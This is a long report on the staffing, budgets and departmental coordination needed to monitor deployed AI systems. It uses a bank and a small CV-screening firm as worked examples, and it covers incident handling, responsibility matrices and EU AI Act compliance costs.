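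For the company, the most important assumption is whether anyone has to be at a desk overnight. A CV screener probably doesn't require that, because recruiters rarely act on a score before the next working day. Four people could take turns being on call, with only the most serious alerts and urgent customer messages getting through at night. The company would have to pay them for being available, but it would lose few working hours. The bank's invoice agent is a better candidate for night cover, since it can send money to the wrong account at any hour, though it might be cheaper to hold its payments until morning.

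For the bank, the number of cases matters more than the night shift:

| Assumption | Bank's review hours a month |
|---|---|
| 20 systems, 383 cases each, five minutes a case | 638 |
| Full check for only the five riskiest systems | 160 |
| Two minutes a case | 255 |
| Ten minutes a case | 1,277 |
| Two reviewers for every case | 1,277 |
| Separate checks for four groups of people | 2,553 |
| Detecting a fall of one percentage point instead of three | About 5,200 |

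The last row is the largest, so the bank should decide for each system how small a decline it needs to detect. A one-point fall in the accuracy of loan decisions may be worth the expense of detecting, but the same fall in complaint summaries probably isn't.

Five minutes is a plausible guess for a CV, but it may be too low for longer documents. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 5.1 minutes on average to review an AI-drafted text for patients. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds just to read a simulated patient record. A loan file is probably closer to the patient record.

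### What the work took in practice

The estimate covers reading cases but not the work around it, which *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* shows can be large. In 2021 and 2022, a team at Stanford audited two models that help identify patients for conversations about end-of-life care. The team had no quick way to learn the right answers, so it asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years.

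The audits covered three departments and took 115 person-hours each on average. Processing and analysing the data took 48 of these. The clinicians gave about 330 answers per department, close to the 383 cases assumed here, but giving and recording them took only about nine hours. In the two departments where the team had to solicit answers, it spent more than twice as long organising personally addressed bags of chocolates as thanks. (The response rates were 89 and 76 per cent.)

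The team estimated that a repeat would take 75 hours because it had already written the code. If the company's monthly check had the same overhead as the repeat, its 32 hours would become about 98. The real figure should be much lower, because software can draw the sample and calculate the results every month. But somebody has to write that software and chase the recruiters who don't reply. The clinicians were also answering about patients they already knew, at one or two minutes each, whereas a recruiter has to read an unfamiliar CV.

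Each audit took eight to ten months, partly because the people involved had other priorities. At that pace, an organisation would check its systems about once a year.

The estimate also leaves out designing the monitoring, which Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, list separately from carrying it out. More importantly, it leaves out the work of responding to real faults. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, describe a system that drafts consultation notes at UW Health, an American hospital group. After a change to a template, the accuracy of the system's diagnosis coding fell from 79 to 35 per cent. Staff noticed the drop through their monitoring, but then had to redesign the template, retrain clinicians and change how they introduced new users to the system. One fault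 like this could easily take more hours than a month of false alerts.

There are few other published figures. Wang and Wang found no estimate of monitoring costs that one hospital could apply to another. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 57 per cent reported operating costs. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* reports that about four full-time staff coordinated the introduction of AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca in 2020 and 2021, not counting the time that senior leaders and other employees spent on it. Much of that work concerned ethical principles, so the staffing figure is a poor guide to the cost of monitoring.

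There is even less information on staffing in finance. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software firm Credo AI, describes the core AI governance team at the payments company Mastercard as small, but does not give its headcount or hours. The team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists, and brings in other specialists when a particular risk requires them.

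### Budgets, team sizes and vacancies

Participants in NIST's workshops repeatedly raised money and staff as obstacles. Rao and colleagues report complaints about the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", especially when people must review outputs or when an agent's tasks run for a long time. Some participants said organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. Participants also described difficulty hiring experts and training existing employees to oversee monitoring. Rao and colleagues also cite literature reporting that many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms, and that security teams may lack the expertise to identify an attack on an AI system. The report doesn't quantify any of these problems.

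The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries, conducted in spring 2024. On average, respondents expected their organisations to need 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year, and 78 per cent gave a number from one to ten. The report describes this number both as the whole team and as extra staff, so it isn't clear which is meant. Only ten respondents said they would need no more people.

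Money was also short, with 64 per cent calling their AI governance budget insufficient and 18 per cent calling it sufficient. Among those with budgets of $1 million to $4.9 million, 55 per cent said they had too little, compared with 31 per cent of those with budgets above $5 million. The report's chart shows 31 per cent citing a shortage of qualified AI professionals as a problem, but its summary gives 23.5 per cent. Only 8 per cent of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional, which suggests that most were giving the work to existing staff.

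These figures are more than two years old, and only 8 per cent of respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 staff. People who run a programme have a reason to say its budget is too small. "AI governance" also includes writing policies and assessing new projects, so the bank can't use 9.8 as a target for its monitoring team.

Many organisations are turning to their privacy staff for AI governance, but privacy teams are shrinking. ISACA (2026), an association for specialists in IT audit and security, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals, and 57 per cent expected the privacy function to become more involved in AI governance. The median privacy team fell from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. Technical privacy roles were understaffed according to 47 per cent of respondents, and 37 per cent said the same of legal and compliance roles. With a sample this large, the decline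 in team size is unlikely to be due to chance, although different people may have answered each year.

Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026) reports one AI governance position for every seven jobs building AI. Vanta sells compliance software, so it benefits if firms worry about this ratio. The right ratio is also unknown, and a firm with good tools might manage with one for every twenty.

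### Ways to fill the gaps

Training existing staff works best for the domain reviewer, because it is easier to teach a recruiter how a screener fails than to teach a data scientist how to recruit. ISACA reports that 48 per cent of privacy teams with skills gaps train interested colleagues from other fields. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS, another case in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, gives special training to "data stewards" in each part of the business, who help their colleagues assess AI projects.

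Organisations may assign the new duty without giving staff time for it. Wang and Wang describe a hospital in Southeast Asia where department representatives kept a chatbot's content up to date on top of their existing work. If the bank asks a recruiter to review CVs for eight hours a month, it should remove eight hours of other work. Otherwise the recruiter will probably skim the CVs.

Sharing specialists makes sense when every system needs their skills but none needs them full time. The bank could have two data scientists serve all 20 systems, and they might notice a fault in one that they had already seen in another. They will be short of time when several systems fail at once, for example after a supplier updates a model that many of them use, so the bank should decide in advance which system to fix first. The company has only one system to monitor, but it could share a security analyst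 with other small software firms, provided the contract protects each firm's logs.

Contractors are useful for work with a clear end, such as building the first set of measurements or testing the screener's security. They are less suitable for investigating alerts, which depends on knowing what changed last month and why. An employee should work alongside any contractor, so that the company keeps what the contractor learned when the contract ends. The power to suspend the screener should stay with someone inside the company, who will have to answer for the decision.

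### Can AI agents do the reviewing?

Reviewing cases takes most of the bank's hours, and AI can do it cheaply. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), language models scored AI-written summaries of patients' records on nine qualities. Clinicians took about ten minutes per summary, while the best model took 22 seconds and cost five cents. On 40 test summaries, its agreement with seven human evaluators was 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the researchers work for Epic, which sells health-record software.

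That agreement compares the median of seven human scores with the median of seven runs of the model, so the relevant price is nearer 35 cents per case. At that price, the bank could have the model judge its 7,660 monthly cases for about $2,700, with no human reading time. Stronger models have come out since.

Automation can also save time when people still check the results. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* compared two ways of extracting data from breast cancer patients' records. Doctors working by hand took about 1,025 hours for 1,336 cases, or 46 minutes each. When a language model extracted the data and doctors validated it, the work took about 96 hours for 1,734 cases, or a little over three minutes each.

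An agent could go further and investigate alerts. It could compare model versions, read the logs, pick out examples and write a short finding. If a person then spent five minutes on each finding instead of 20 on each alert, the bank's four hours a day would fall to one.

The argument against using agents is that somebody has to check their work. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that AI may reduce some clerical tasks while creating oversight work, and that hospitals should measure both before claiming that AI saves work. The evidence on whether it saves work overall is mixed. Wang and Wang cite an analysis of 200 consultations in which clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to AI-drafted notes, though nobody timed the edits. They also cite a German study in which documentation became more efficient with no significant increase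 in revisions.

Having AI agents check one another doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Croxford and colleagues also had several AI judges discuss each summary before agreeing on a score. For one summary, the human evaluators' median score for organisation was 3 out of 5. A single AI judge also gave it 3 because one statement was out of order, but the group quickly agreed on 5. Judges that score separately can't influence one another like this. By contrast, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a panel of AI judges reliably reproduced experts' fact-checking, and recommends such panels for continuous monitoring.

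How much time a judge saves depends largely on how long its test results stay valid. Suppose the company wants to estimate the share of the screener's wrong scores that its judge catches, to within about eight percentage points. If the true share is 80 per cent, it needs to test the judge on about 96 wrong scores. With 5 per cent of scores wrong, recruiters would have to read about 1,920 CVs to find that many. This would take 160 hours, as long as five months of ordinary review, so the judge saves time only if the results stay valid for more than five months.

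A recruiter's opinion of a CV will probably remain useful when the company replaces the screener's model or the judge, at least until the jobs or applicants change. A reviewer's opinion of a complaint summary applies only to that summary, so when a new model writes new summaries, the reviewers have to start again.

Agents that investigate alerts are also hard to check from their track record, because real faults are so rare that an agent could dismiss every alert and nearly always be right. The person reading its findings would soon learn to trust it. Gaube and colleagues note that people struggle to stay vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring, and reading one correct dismissal after another is that kind of work. The bank would do better to have the agent collect the evidence without giving a verdict, even if each alert then takes a person ten minutes instead of five.

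## Coordinating departments, and the problem of siloed responsibilities in large firms

An alert about the bank's CV screener concerns at least the recruitment, IT, legal and procurement departments. Their responsibilities are siloed if each holds part of the information about the screener or part of the authority over it, and shares little of either with the others.

### From an alert to a decision

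Suppose the bank's monitoring software sends an alert about the screener on Wednesday 1 March 2028. In January, 30 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men scored high enough for a recruiter to read their CVs early. In February, 21 per cent of women and 33 per cent of men did. With a good plan, the bank could decide what to do by Friday.

| Step | Who supplies information | Who decides | By when |
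|---|---|---|---|
| First check: is the gap real? | Monitoring engineer | Data scientist | Wednesday 1 March |
| Diagnosis: what caused it? | IT, recruiters, the company | Data scientist | Friday 3 March, noon |
| Harm: who has lost what? | Recruiters, legal | Head of recruitment | Friday, 3 p.m. |
| Decision: continue, restrict, roll back or stop? | All of the above | Head of recruitment | Friday, 4 p.m. |
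| Notice to the company and the authority | Data scientist, recruiters | Head of legal | Saturday 4 March, noon |
| Record of the case | Everyone involved | Head of recruitment | Wednesday 8 March |

February's applicants were 700 women and 800 men, enough that a gap of 12 percentage points would arise by chance less than one time in a million. The data scientist also has to check whether the mix of vacancies changed. If many more women than usual applied for jobs where few people of either sex get a high score, women's overall rate of high scores would fall even if the screener treated everyone alike. Comparing men and women within each vacancy would reveal this.

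To find the cause, the data scientist copies 50 CVs, adds a one-year career break to each copy and has the screener score both sets. The copies score six points lower on average. The company then confirms that it released version 4.1 on 1 February and that a new engineer had removed the instruction to ignore employment gaps, thinking it was a mistake.

To estimate the harm, the bank can start from January's rate of 30 per cent. At that rate, 210 of the 700 women would have scored high enough, but only 147 did, so about 63 women were ranked lower in a month. Recruiters then check which vacancies are still open, because the bank can reconsider applicants for those jobs.

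The head of recruitment has four options. Continuing to use the system would be reasonable if the gap had turned out to be harmless. Restricting it might mean using the scores only to schedule interviews. Rolling back to version 4.0 would probably remove the fault, but only the company can do that, and after a serious incident it would first have to inform the authorities. Stopping use leaves the system unchanged for investigators, and the AI Act requires it when fundamental rights may be at risk, so the bank stops using the system.

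Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must first inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The bank therefore has to contact the authority itself, even though the company is responsible for the full report.

The record should let somebody else reconstruct the decision. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes how the stock exchange operator Nasdaq does this for the AI that monitors its markets for manipulation. Nasdaq's audit trail includes the original alert, the supporting data, the human decision and any later change to the model. The bank should also record the options it rejected, because an authority may well ask why the bank didn't stop sooner.

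Some organisations respond to an AI incident by rejecting responsibility, denying the harm or refusing to correct it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, applied 288 labels to such cases. The incidents come from public reports, so problems that firms fixed quietly are probably missing.

### Who may stop the system

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists clearly defined authority to take disruptive action, such as disabling an application, among the conditions for responding well to incidents. Even leading AI developers often leave this vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers. Nine scored 25 per cent or less on whether they say who owns each risk, and only Microsoft explicitly named risk owners. Customers cannot tell whether a company has clearer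 rules internally than it publishes.

The more disruptive it would be to stop a system, the more senior the person who decides should be. If the bank stopped its CV screener, its recruiters would have about 70 CVs to read per working day, which would take them six hours in total at five minutes each. The head of recruitment can safely make that decision alone. Stopping the loan-scoring system would leave about 4,800 applications a day to assess by hand. At ten minutes each, they would take 800 hours, the full working day of more than 100 loan officers. Unless the bank has a fallback ready, such as an older model kept in working order, nobody will dare to stop loan scoring, even if the procedure allows it.

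The bank should also set a default for when nobody decides whether to stop a system after an alert. In most organisations the system keeps running, so any fault continues until someone acts. The bank could instead require IT to disconnect the screener 24 hours after a confirmed alert unless the head of recruitment has signed a reason to continue. A mistaken stop would add six hours of reading a day, which is a small burden given that the screener influences who gets a job.

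### A responsibility matrix for the bank

A responsibility matrix lists tasks in rows and people or departments in columns. Each cell shows whether that person or department does the task, answers for the result, gives advice beforehand or hears about it afterwards. Managers often call it a RACI matrix, after "responsible, accountable, consulted, informed". Here is one for the bank's use of the CV screener.

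| Task | Data science | Recruitment | IT | Legal | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and diagnose an alert | Does and answers | Consulted | Consulted | Informed | – |
| Judge the harm | Consulted | Does and answers | – | Consulted | – |
| Stop the screener | Informed | Answers | Does | Informed | Informed |
| Notify the company and the authority | Consulted | Consulted | Informed | Does and answers | Consulted |
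| Reconsider affected applicants | Consulted | Does and answers | – | Consulted | – |
| Pass on the company's change notices | Informed | Informed | Informed | – | Does and answers |
| Keep the case record | Consulted | Does and answers | Consulted | Consulted | – |

The matrix makes exactly one department accountable for each task, and the working version should name a person in that department. The bank should also limit how many departments it marks as "consulted", because each of them can delay the decision. For this reason, the bank only informs legal that the screener has stopped.

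*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance research, recommends assigning these responsibilities before deployment rather than working them out after an incident. Its list includes redress for users, which engineers could easily omit from a matrix. The bank's matrix covers this in the row on reconsidering applicants.

A matrix can look complete even if nobody follows it. Kim and colleagues' assurance method pairs a matrix with interviews, in which an assessor asks each person whether they did their part. The bank could do a simpler version in an afternoon by asking all five departments who may stop the screener. If it gets three different answers, the departments are not following the matrix.

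### How the bank could lose 14 days

Now suppose the bank has no such plan. An analyst in recruitment still establishes on Friday 3 March that the screener marks women down for career breaks, but has to work out whom to tell. The last column shows the days left until Saturday 18 March, the deadline under the safest reading of the 15-day limit for reporting a serious incident.

| Date | Department | What it does | Hours of work | Days left |
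|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 3 March | Recruitment | Establishes the fault and opens an IT ticket | 4 | 15 |
| Wed 8 March | IT | Finds the service running normally and closes the ticket | 1 | 10 |
| Fri 10 March | Recruitment | Writes to legal instead | 1 | 8 |
| Tue 14 March | Legal | Concludes that this is probably a serious incident and asks procurement for the supplier's contact | 3 | 4 |
| Thu 16 March | Procurement | Finds the contract and writes to the company's sales address | 1 | 2 |
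| Fri 17 March | The company | The founder reads the message | – | 1 |

The bank took 14 days to do ten hours of work. No department took more than three working days to respond, which few offices would consider slow, but the delays added up because each department waited for the one before it. If the analyst had contacted all the departments on the first day, the case would have waited only about five days, the time the slowest one took.

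The European Commission's draft guidance gives the bank 24 hours to inform the company, and that deadline passed long ago. If the incident also counts as a widespread infringement, the two-day limit ran out on Sunday 5 March, before IT had opened the ticket. Meanwhile, the screener has kept scoring applications, and about 30 more women have moved down the ranking.

The company can still send an incomplete report on Saturday. It would have until 1 April if the deadline ran from the day the founder read the message, but the law doesn't clearly allow that. The authority may also have questions straight away. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the draft, providers are expected to respond to the authorities within 24 hours during an investigation. The company can't do that if the figures on men and women are with a bank department that closes for the weekend.

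### Why the departments lost the case

For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people with AI-related jobs in Ireland and the UK. Ten described siloed departments and gaps in communication, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. The researchers found participants through their own professional networks, so these figures don't show how common silos are. One of the ten who described silos worked at a firm of 10 to 50 people, so silos can also form in small firms.

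McCormack and colleagues also cite research finding that silos form mainly because people talk to those whose tasks resemble their own, and not necessarily because the organisation chart separates them. Moving the bank's recruiters and engineers into one department might therefore change little if they still do different work.

#### Logs and definitions

The information about the fault was in three places. The company's log held the scores, recruitment's software held the decisions, and a restricted file held the applicants' sex. Nobody could calculate the pass rates for men and women without data from at least two of them. A shared code for each applicant solves the technical problem of linking the records, but each department still has to agree in advance to release its data, or the request becomes another hand-over between departments.

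IT closed the ticket because the problem did not meet its definition of an incident, which for an IT department usually means that a service is down or slow. A security team looks for intruders, a data-protection officer for leaked personal data, and a recruiter for complaints. If a screening tool returns unfair scores quickly and securely, IT, security and data protection see no incident, and recruiters hear no complaints because applicants don't know their scores.

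The law adds more definitions of an incident. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that banks already report IT incidents under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. Article 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of high-risk systems such as loan scoring to report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. So if the bank's own loan-scoring system crashed, IT might have to report the crash under DORA, while legal would handle unfair loan decisions under the AI Act.

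An analyst cannot reasonably be expected to decide which laws apply to an incident. A better arrangement is for staff to report anything an AI system does that might harm somebody to a single address, and for the legal department to work out the applicable laws afterwards. Some reports will be trivial, but rejecting those takes minutes.

#### Many bodies and no decider

Firms often respond to a failure by creating a committee. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this can make matters worse, because new governance bodies overlap with legal, compliance and IT departments and spread responsibility without making clear who decides. Firms may also set up such bodies largely to look responsible to regulators and investors. The paper is conceptual and offers these claims as hypotheses, without measuring them.

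The case studies contain similar problems. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) assesses a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. The company is apparently LVMH, the luxury group where five of the paper's nine authors work. The group had a charter on responsible AI, but often no single route for escalating high-risk projects. Units might deal with incidents themselves without telling the rest of the group. Yet more than half of the AI systems in use had been developed jointly with the group, so a fault in one unit's system could easily be present in others. The findings are based on interviews and documents, because the researchers had no access to the systems' data or code.

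Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank that uses AI to detect fraud. The problems were mostly in how staff handled alerts, not in the model's predictions. Alerts went to the wrong team or stayed open because no group was responsible for the next step, and customer-service staff sometimes contacted clients about alerts that the fraud team hadn't yet checked. The bank mapped each step in handling an alert and reassigned each decision. Fraud analysts could now close weak alerts themselves, fraud operations concentrated on escalating confirmed cases, and customer service waited for the fraud review before contacting clients. According to the article, which gives no figures, this reduced delays and mistaken escalations. The approach should work equally well for monitoring alerts.

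#### Budgets and unread notices

The bank's IT department connected the screener using a project budget that ended at launch. Recruitment benefits from the screener but has no money for checking CVs. Each department can reasonably say that monitoring is not its job. Participants interviewed by McCormack and colleagues reported that departments had this attitude towards compliance documentation, seeing it as a distraction from their main goals and preferring to leave it to another department.

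Some of the same participants also said that company bonuses often depended on targets such as obtaining a compliance certificate, which rewards staff for passing an assessment rather than for finding faults. A participant in the workshops reported by Rao and colleagues said that suppliers have little incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. The bank could address its part of the problem by approving only AI projects whose budgets include at least two years of monitoring, charged to the department that owns the system.

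The bank could have avoided the problem. In January, the vendor had announced version 4.1, including a change in how it treated employment gaps, in an email to the procurement buyer who had signed the contract. The buyer filed the email as one of dozens of routine notices that week. Someone in recruitment would probably have seen the danger at once.

### What the bank and the company should tell each other

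The contract should name each side's contacts for notices. The bank's contacts are the head of recruitment and a shared mailbox that several people read, with a copy to procurement. The company's contact should be an emergency number that somebody answers at weekends.

| Information | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change, with test results by group | Company | Bank | At least 30 days before |
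| Fault found at another customer | Company | Bank | Within 24 hours |
| Pass rates by sex and age group, and how often recruiters overrule the score | Bank | Company | Monthly |
| Suspected serious incident | Bank | Company | Within 24 hours |

Only the last row reflects a legal deadline, and that only in draft. The others are what a sensible contract might contain.

The bank may hesitate to share its figures, and it has some good reasons. Rao and colleagues cite research on two legal obstacles: logs can contain personal data, and firms may have promised their customers confidentiality. Sharing monthly totals avoids most of these problems. The company can see from the totals that women's pass rate fell by nine points after an update without reading anyone's CV, though the bank should leave out any group with only a handful of applicants.

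The company's other customers also benefit when the bank shares its figures. They receive the remaining 500 of the 2,000 CVs the screener handles each month, or about 50 each if there are ten customers. With perhaps 25 women and 25 men a month, none could tell a 12-point gap from chance. Only the bank has enough applicants to detect the fault quickly, and the others will learn of it only if the bank tells the company and the company tells them.

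A deployer usually has to take some of its supplier's claims on trust. Ten of the 15 people interviewed by McCormack and colleagues described having to place "blind faith" in other firms' compliance, and participants felt that even a site visit couldn't fully confirm it. But the bank can test some claims itself. If it had scored the same 50 CVs every week, and some of them contained career breaks, it would have detected the new treatment of those breaks in the first week of February, whether or not anyone read the email.

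### Central, departmental and mixed structures

Eight of the bank's departments are involved with the screener: recruitment, data science, IT, security, legal, data protection, procurement and risk. If each had to keep in touch with all the others, there would be 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 links. If one of them coordinated the others, there would be seven. Adding a ninth department would add eight links in the first arrangement and one in the second.

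With a coordinator, a message from IT to legal takes two steps, and all seven links fail if the coordinator is on holiday without a deputy. During an incident, IT and legal should therefore still talk directly, while the coordinator makes sure they do and keeps track of what they agree.

A larger question is who does the monitoring itself.

| | Central team | Team in each department | Central rules, departments carry them out |
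|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates an alert | Central analysts | The department's own staff | The department, with central help in serious cases |
| What works well | Consistent methods; sees faults that several systems share | Quick; knows the work and the people affected | Common definitions and local knowledge |
| What it costs | Queues; missing context | Duplicated effort; records that don't match | Time spent agreeing who does what |

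#### What centralising costs

Suppose a central team at the bank has to approve every prompt edit. If each of the 20 systems has two edits a month and each review takes half a day, the reviews occupy one person full time. Every edit then waits in that person's queue, including urgent fixes. Limiting central approval to the five riskiest systems would reduce the work to five days a month.

The loss of local knowledge is harder to quantify. When the bank opens its graduate scheme, the average applicant's work experience falls sharply. A recruiter knows why immediately, but a central analyst sees only an alert and may spend a day looking for a broken data feed or, worse, adjust the baseline without asking whether the screener treats graduates fairly.

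Separating oversight from the departments it covers can also make people less open. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, each from a different federal, state or municipal agency. Standalone units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility did most of the oversight of digital projects and could veto them. Officials often described the relationship as adversarial, and some said they censored themselves or scaled back their plans before approaching these units. A bank whose central team mostly rejects proposals should expect its departments to share less information with that team.

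The same interviews point to a gap in oversight after launch. Project teams consulted the oversight units when something specific happened, such as a new project or a new kind of data, but the agencies did not generally treat oversight as continuous once a system had been approved. This approach is less suited to a CV screener than to a physical structure such as a bridge. Schmitz and colleagues argue that it is least suited to AI agents, because they act often and across departments, and referring each event to a separate unit would take far too much time.

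#### The case for a mixed structure

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agencies should coordinate oversight centrally but spread the work among the departments that use the agents. Interviewees who had worked in steering teams drawn from several departments reported more successful projects. This evidence is thin because it comes from six officials, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated. Colleagues from other departments may also have been more willing to join successful projects.

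Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a very different organisation. They propose that the group set minimum standards and define roles, central staff provide tools and training, and business units monitor their own systems and report incidents. They also advise putting visibility before control, so that the group at least knows where it uses AI and who evaluates it. They based this structure on the problems they found and don't report testing it.

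The two studies examined very different organisations and still agree, which is encouraging, but neither compares outcomes under the three structures. The main argument for the mixed structure is that the other two have known defects.

Splitting the work between a central team and the departments seems the best choice for the bank. The central team would keep the inventory, define what an incident is, set the log format and coordinate serious cases. Recruitment would own the screener, investigate its alerts with a data scientist's help and have the power to stop it. The main danger is confusion over who does what. If each team thinks the other is watching the pass rates, nobody will be, and the bank would be worse off than with either of the simpler structures.

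Departments also need time to oversee AI tools. The German officials said colleagues outside the digital units were short of both digital skills and time, so overseeing imperfect tools felt like an extra burden.

Rules work better when they are part of the software people already use. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank whose AI committee records the risk level of each approved use, the checks this level requires, and who may approve changes to the model. The bank built these requirements into its credit-approval system so that the staff who deal with borrowers can't skip them. Both the business side and the risk department must sign any exception.

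### The three-lines model

Banks usually organise responsibility for risk in three lines. The staff who run an activity are responsible for its risks and control them day to day. A risk or compliance department sets limits, monitors whether staff keep to them and challenges their judgement. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board, independently of the managers it examines. For the screener, the three lines would be recruitment, the risk department and the bank's internal auditors.

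Lanzolla and colleagues found this division of responsibilities at a bank with a model for raising customers' credit limits. The analytics team documents the training data, the decision thresholds and its tests for bias. An independent model-risk unit then reviews the documentation with help from credit and regulatory experts. The model goes live only after internal audit has verified that everyone followed the steps.

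The EU has adopted a similar scheme for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code asks a developer to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The last three correspond roughly to the three lines, and oversight is at board level. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to the bank, but the requirement to provide these resources would be worth copying, because a risk department can challenge very little without access to the screener's log.

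In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person owns risks or advises those who do, and someone who does both ends up reviewing their own decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic's published policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer without specifying which of these roles the officer has.

The model also includes little guidance on speed. If recruitment has to ask the risk department before stopping the screener, the bank has added another hand-over. A better rule is that either department may stop the screener, but both must agree to restart it.

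Suppose two departments judge independently, and each would stop a faulty screener 80 per cent of the time. If either can stop it, the bank stops a faulty system 96 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent if both have to agree. Letting either department stop a system also causes more mistaken stops. If each department wrongly stops a sound system in 5 per cent of alerts, the bank will do so in almost 10 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent if both have to agree. That is worth accepting for a screener that six hours of reading a day can replace. For loan scoring, it depends on how good the fallback is.

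But the two departments will rarely be fully independent. If the risk department relies on the pass rates that recruitment sends it, an error in those figures will mislead both, so the risk department should sometimes draw its own sample from the log and calculate the rates itself.

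## How the burden falls on small firms

The company has no risk department and no internal auditors, so it avoids most of the bank's coordination problems. Its main difficulty is cost, because much of monitoring and documenting an AI system takes about the same effort in a firm of 40 people as in one of 20,000.

### Costs that don't shrink with the firm

Reading the AI Act, writing a monitoring plan, building a log and setting up alerts are fixed costs. A company whose AI system scores CVs has to do all of this whether it scores 2,000 a month or two million. The monthly accuracy check is nearly a fixed cost too, because the sample size it needs hardly depends on volume.

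The most-quoted cost figures are for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires from every provider of a high-risk system. It consists of the written procedures and responsibilities by which a provider keeps its AI systems in line with requirements. The usual estimate is €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

That upkeep is 1.8 per cent of the company's revenue but only 0.002 per cent of the bank's. The company has one system, but even if the bank paid the same amount for each of its 20, it would spend less than 0.04 per cent of its revenue. The upkeep comes to about €3 for every CV the company scores, and about six cents for every application the bank's loan-scoring system handles.

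### Where the estimate comes from

The well-known range is one expert's estimate for one industry, with some support from others. It appears in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while it was preparing the Act. The researchers interviewed Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees that launches one medical device and has no quality management system. They then presented the figures at a workshop, where six of the 11 people who responded thought them the most realistic estimates.

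| Item | Cost of setting up |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Information security system | €30,000 |
| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 |
| Training and documentation | €14,800–34,800 |
| Outside review of the product's documentation | €3,000–7,500 |
| Total | €193,000–330,050 |

The yearly €71,400 consists of €9,000 for an outside audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee at €32 an hour. Most of the experts at the workshop thought this wage was too low for AI specialists. The estimate leaves out legal advice and the sales a firm loses while it waits for certification, and it has no separate line for reading samples or investigating alerts.

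Other assumptions make the estimate too high for the company. The estimate assumes 100 staff, but the company has 40, and Renda and colleagues suggest treating roughly half of the set-up costs as fixed and the rest as proportional to staff. The estimate also includes outside assessments, which the company doesn't need. According to the preamble of the European Union's amending regulation, the only stand-alone high-risk systems these assessments currently apply to are biometric ones, so the provider of a CV screener assesses its own product.

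| Assumptions | Set-up | Yearly upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 100 staff, no quality management system yet | €193,000–330,000 | €71,400 |
| 100 staff, existing system to upgrade | €118,000–175,000 | €71,400 |
| 40 staff, no system yet | €135,000–231,000 | €71,400 |
| 40 staff, no system yet, no outside assessors | €87,000–157,000 | €62,400 |

The last row fits the company best. Set-up would cost 2 to 4 per cent of one year's revenue, and upkeep would cost 1.6 per cent of revenue a year after that. This is well below the usual figures but still a serious expense for a firm of this size.

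The upkeep in the second row is probably too high. The study's own text describes the full-time post as normal business practice for a firm that already has a quality management system, which would leave only the €9,000 audit as a new cost. (Anyone who looks up the original table should know that its two column headings are swapped.)

Renda and colleagues called it "almost futile" to estimate one-off compliance costs for the EU economy as a whole, because neither the requirements nor the testing standards were settled.

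### The dispute, and newer estimates

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting the cost of the quality management system would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one.

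CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, also objected. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that the critics had simply added €330,000 and €71,400 together. It points out that a firm pays the full amount only if it starts without a quality management system, and that only providers of high-risk systems need one.

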